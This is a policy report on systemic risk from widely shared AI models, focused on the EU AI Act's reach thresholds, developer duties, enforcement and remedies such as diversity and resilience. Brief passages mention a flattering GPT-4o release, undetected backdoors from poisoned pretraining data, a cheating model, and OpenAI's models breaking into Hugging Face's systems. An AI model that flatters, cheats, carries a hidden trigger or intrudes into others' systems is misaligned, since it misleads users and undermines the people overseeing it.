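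After the CrowdStrike update, technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, but OpenAI removed the flattering version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in about a day without users having to do anything. A supplier with many customers may also notice an attack on one of them and block it for the rest.

Central repair can greatly reduce the time customers spend with a fault. Suppose a developer needs five days to find and fix a fault that affects 1,000 customers. If the developer runs the model for all of them, they spend a total of 5,000 customer-days with the fault. If each customer runs its own copy and takes another 60 days on average to install the fix, the total is 65,000.

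How fast a repair arrives depends on how customers get the model:

| What the customer uses | When a faulty update arrives | When a repair arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The newest version on the developer's servers | As soon as it is released | As soon as it is released |
| A fixed older version on the developer's servers | When the customer changes version | When the customer changes version or the developer withdraws the old one |
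| A downloaded copy | When the owner installs it | When the owner installs it |

A customer may choose a fixed version so that its product behaves consistently over time. Vaid fixed the version of each OpenAI model for a similar reason, to keep the experiments comparable. A fixed version protects the customer from faulty updates, but it also preserves any flaw it already has. The developer can force a change by withdrawing the version, but doing so would disrupt products that work well with it.

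Downloaded models have the same advantage to a greater degree, and they keep working when the developer's servers fail. But a customer that has fine-tuned its copy has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing after installing a corrected base model. Owners of a renamed copy several steps removed from the original may never learn that the correction applies to their model.

Central repair also depends on someone noticing the fault and having a sound version to restore. OpenAI noticed its fault within days and had a sound version ready. But a backdoor may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it, and if the poisoned text was in the pretraining data, earlier versions of the model may contain the backdoor too. The developer would then have to find the trigger or retrain the model, while every customer stayed exposed.

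Even a fast repair comes too late to prevent some harm. Restoring the old GPT-4o did not help people who had already acted on bad advice. Correcting a model that cheats would leave the cheats already accepted into the shared records, where other agents could copy them until someone removed them.

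## How law and regulators treat reach and shared dependence

The developer of a shared model can repair a fault for every customer at once, but if it doesn't, other people bear most of the harm. The European Union (EU) responded with the AI Act, a 2024 law that places duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, with further duties for models with "systemic risk".

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postpones the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. It does not change the definition of systemic risk, the thresholds, the developers' duties or the maximum fines for models.

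### Where reach enters the definition

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that companies build on it.

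Reach is therefore one of two ways for a risk to have enough impact, while the link to advanced capabilities applies in every case.

Under Article 51, a model gets the classification if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that has equivalent "capabilities or an impact". Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

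Two invented models show how these parts fit together. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

| | Osprey | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 500 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training computation | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Registered business users in the EU | 40 | 60,000 |
| Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Yes | No |
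| Presumed to have high impact through reach | No | Yes |
| Extra duties for systemic risk | Yes, unless the Commission accepts that it poses none | Only if the Commission designates it |

Osprey's developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, even though hardly anyone uses the model. The developer can argue that Osprey poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) supports this option, arguing that advanced capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk. Otherwise, a leading model with near-perfect safeguards would still count as a systemic risk. But having few users would be a weak argument on its own, because foreseeable harm, such as help with a cyberattack, can make a model a systemic risk even without wide reach.

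The Act may cover even a model with no outside users. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that their in-house models are exempt. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

Training Wren took about 7 percent of the threshold computation, so its developer has no extra duties unless the Commission acts. Wren's 60,000 business users satisfy one criterion in Annex XIII, but the Commission would still have to weigh the others. The phrase "capabilities or an impact" suggests that reach could be enough, but the definition of systemic risk suggests otherwise, because Wren's risks do not come from capabilities found only in the most advanced models.

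The European Commission, in its published answers on the Act, describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or from "other models that have an equivalent impact". That would leave room to designate Wren. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, as its *General FAQ* acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The number of registered business users is also a poor measure of reach. If Wren's weights are free to download, nobody has to register. If a software firm uses Wren in a product for 200 hospitals, the firm may count as a business user, but the hospitals probably do not. A model could therefore support a great deal of work in the EU with fewer than 10,000 registered business users, a number that any popular paid model will easily pass.

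### What developers have to do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give certain information to authorities and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are exceptions for some free, open-source models. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises:

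- The developer evaluates the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- It assesses and reduces possible systemic risks.
- It monitors serious incidents, reports them and deals with them.
- It protects the model adequately against cyberattacks.

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the risk assessment covers the model's use as well as its development and sale. A developer should therefore consider how many organisations depend on its model, at least where that dependence worsens the kind of risk being assessed.

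The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk. A developer that signs this chapter writes down how it will identify risks, which risks it will accept and what it will do about the rest. It also sends a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must send a first report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

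The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Hacker and colleagues list the characteristics that, under the Code, help make a risk systemic, including dependence on reach, high speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal. All four could apply to a faulty update of a popular model.

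Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove that a developer complies with the law. The preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendments states that the codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although Hacker and colleagues write that signatories benefit from one. A developer can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, developers of systemic-risk models who follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

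### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine developers until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission says developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a developer to correct problems or reduce risks, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes. On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted procedural rules for these evaluations, which cover access through APIs, according to another law firm, Sorainen (2026). The powers apply wherever the developer has its headquarters. The maximum fine is

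the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover

The percentage matters for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For one with €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, had found the office very cooperative before August. The requests show that the office now expects developers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

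Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Under the 2026 amendments, a company can decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, but any answer it gives must be correct. That rule does not cover requests about models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request about a model can itself lead to a fine.

The AI Office also receives information from outside. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on a model to report suspected violations by its developer. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can alert it to models that may pose systemic risk. These channels could help with a model like Wren, because the companies that depend on it may notice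 a problem before its developer does.

The EU AI Office has few staff for this work. The Associated Press reported a new enforcement team of 38 people, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026), while Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 2026 amendments require "adequate resources" for the office but set no staff number. They also expand its work to include supervising most products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI systems that form part of very large online platforms.

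### What duties on one model can miss

A developer can carry out all four Article 55 duties for its own model and still contribute to a failure that involves other models or organisations. Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| One widely used model | Biased output from a leading model affects hiring, lending and content moderation |
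| Several models | Financial firms' models learned from similar data, so the firms react alike and amplify a market swing |
| A model and a platform | Grok produces sexual images of people without their consent, and they spread on X |
| A model and an institution | Predictive policing software sends officers to places that past bias singled out |

Article 55 is best suited to failures of a single model. When several models fail together, each developer may have tested its own model properly without learning how that model's errors overlap with those of rival models. None of the four duties clearly requires developers to compare their models' errors. The AI Office could make the comparison, since it can obtain access to models from different companies, but it would need suitable tests and enough staff.

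A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly covers harm that involves a platform. Its main duties depend on reach alone and apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess risks from illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. In January 2026 the Commission used this law to open an investigation into X over Grok, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate such images without adequate safeguards.

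Hacker and colleagues think the older Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They mainly object to the AI Act's use of the word "specific". On one reading, a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must be unique to the most advanced models. Almost nothing would then be systemic, because older models pose the same kinds of risk. On the broadest reading, the capability behind a risk only has to be present in advanced models, so discrimination and false statements could count as systemic.

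Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broad reading but conclude that the law fits a narrower one, in which a risk is systemic only if the most advanced models make it significantly greater. Suppose Osprey and Wren are equally likely to mark down older job applicants. On the narrower reading, that bias would not be a systemic risk, even if every large employer in the EU used one of them.

They also criticise the Code for leaving discrimination and false information out of its four named risks. Signatories must consider fundamental rights, but they have more freedom in how they do so. But the Commission's August announcement lists threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that developers must address, so the AI Office may interpret the duty more broadly than the Code's short list suggests.

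The requirement for an impact on the "Union market" causes a similar problem. If every employer wrongly rejects the same person, that person suffers a serious harm that may barely show up in economic figures. Hacker and colleagues argue that the EU market has always included legal protection for fundamental rights, so courts could count such a harm. They would still prefer the law to define systemic risk separately from the list of models subject to extra duties.

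### Gains made outside the model

Another weakness of rules that depend on training computation is that a model can become more capable after training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three main ways this happens. A user can use more computation for each answer, build the model into a system with tools and other agents, or combine it with something the developer does not have, such as classified data.

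In one example they cite, a method of combining many attempts let a Qwen model with 4 billion weights match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. If someone did the same with Wren, its training computation would stay at 7.2 × 10²³ and the legal presumption would not change. In another example, Google DeepMind combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger to make Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown security flaw. Once someone publishes the design of such a system, others can copy it cheaply.

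Goemans and colleagues also point out that tests of a model cannot predict the shared flaws and chains of failures that come with wide use, because these depend on who adopts the model and how they connect it to other things.

They propose rules for complete systems, companies, agents and cloud services to supplement, not replace, rules for models. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the proposal because rules for complete systems would shift some of the regulatory burden to customers.

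### The case for regulating at the source

Few companies can afford a frontier training run, so regulators have few developers to supervise. Even a fully staffed AI Office could not inspect every hospital and employer in the EU that uses these models. Developers can also examine the weights and training data, which most of their customers never see.

Goemans and colleagues add that improvements made outside the model often depend on how capable the model is. Complex systems of tools and agents tend to work better with a more capable model, so testing the model still gives useful information about what others might build with it.

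A computation threshold is crude but practical. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, though it cannot know how popular the model will be. Hacker and colleagues accept that a clear threshold can spare small companies and direct a regulator's limited time to the most likely sources of harm, but they object to treating it as a definition of systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it. How well the Act handles reach will therefore depend a good deal on whether the Commission is willing to designate a model like Wren.

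### Which part of the risk each remedy changes

The size of a joint failure depends on how often each deployment fails, how closely the failures are related, how many deployments there are and how much harm follows, and no single remedy changes all four.

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and repair by the developer | How often the model fails | Covers one model at a time |
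| Testing in the place of use | How often the model's flaws cause harm there | Does not show how many others have the same flaw |
| Supervision of critical suppliers | Knowledge of shared dependence, and the length of outages | Mostly limited to finance |
| Spare systems | Harm from each failure | The spare may fail too |
| Different models | How closely failures are related | Models share many errors |
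| Incident reporting | How long a fault lasts and how far it spreads | Starts after something has gone wrong |
| Limits on shared dependence | The largest number that one fault can reach | May force some users onto worse models |

The AI Act classifies certain uses as high-risk, including CV-sorting software, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure (European Commission, *AI Act*). Companies that provide such systems will have to test them and manage their risks. Testing for a specific use can catch a bias that matters there but that the model's developer never thought to look for. The 2026 amendments postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

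The amendments also strengthen the link between the two levels of regulation. The maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide, and a company that breaks this rule can be fined. A maker of hiring software could use such an agreement to learn about a model's known weaknesses and get notice of updates, but it still would not learn how many of its competitors use the same model.

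**Supervision of critical suppliers.** Financial regulators already collect some of this information. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks and other financial firms keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors use the registers to designate critical suppliers each year, and a Lead Overseer supervises each one (Springlex, 2024). The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The registers also cover important subcontractors, so they could show that a bank's fraud checker and loan assistant depend on the same model.

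In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate critical suppliers to finance, and the Bank of England and two other regulators can then set rules for them. The regime began in January 2025, but a year later Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. In both systems, designation depends on how much finance relies on a supplier, not on how capable its technology is, so the supplier of a modest model like Wren could qualify. Hospitals and employers have no equivalent EU-wide register for AI models.

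**Spare systems and different models.** A second model helps most if it fails at different times from the first. If each fails with probability p and their failures have correlation r, the chance that both fail is

p² + rp(1 − p)

Suppose one model serves as a backup for another, and each fails on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If the correlation between their failures is 0.1, both fail on about one day in 900. Separately developed models often make the same mistakes, so a regulator that wants real diversity should measure this correlation and not just count suppliers. Trained staff or a simple rule can also serve as the backup.

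An incident report from one customer can help a developer fix a fault before others encounter it. But reports about the same model may go to different regulators. The developer of a systemic-risk model reports to the AI Office, while makers of high-risk systems will mostly report to national authorities. If a hospital's supplier in Spain and an employer's supplier in Poland each report an incident without naming the model, it may go unnoticed that the same model caused both.

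**Limits on shared dependence.** Banking rules generally stop a bank from lending more than a quarter of its core capital to one borrower or group. A similar rule for AI could limit the share of hospitals in a region that rely on one model. Take the earlier example of 1,000 hospitals, in which harm grows with the square of the number that fail on the same day. One shared model that failed on one day in 200 gave an expected harm of 5,000. If four models serve 250 hospitals each, fail independently and are only half as reliable, the result is

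4 × 250² × 0.01 × 0.99 + 10² = 2,575

Expected harm falls by about half, even though the total number of failures doubles. The advantage shrinks if the four models fail together or if harm grows more slowly than the square. The AI Act contains no such limit. Such a limit would be hard to enforce without something like the financial registers, and it could stop a hospital from choosing the best model.

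### The case for resilience

A different approach is to prepare society to cope with failures, whichever model causes them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They therefore urge governments to reform institutions.

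For shared models, resilience mainly reduces the harm from each failure. A hospital whose doctors can still write discharge summaries themselves is better prepared for an outage, a bad update or an attack, without having to predict which will happen. Goemans and colleagues also recommend resilience as a complement to regulating models, systems and companies.

Resilience is less useful for harms that people do not notice or cannot undo. A rejected applicant cannot appeal a hiring model's decision without knowing that a model made it. Nagaraj and Lee's case for prevention is stronger for irreversible harms. Resilience also costs money during the long periods when nothing fails, and a company that competes on price may cut it first. Governments would probably have to require or pay for some of it.

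### The approach of the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law for foundation models, but some states regulate the models' developers. Goemans and colleagues describe the laws of California, New York and the EU as focusing on how leading developers build and release models.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

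Neither Osprey nor Wren would reach California's computation threshold, and the state's law, unlike the EU's, includes no power to designate a model because of its reach. Thousands of wrongful rejections by different employers would also be hard to fit into the definition of a single catastrophic incident. Other laws, such as those against employment discrimination, still apply to each employer.

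In finance, the American approach is closer to the EU's. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. If the supplier of a model that many banks share provides one of these services, regulators could examine the model without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law.
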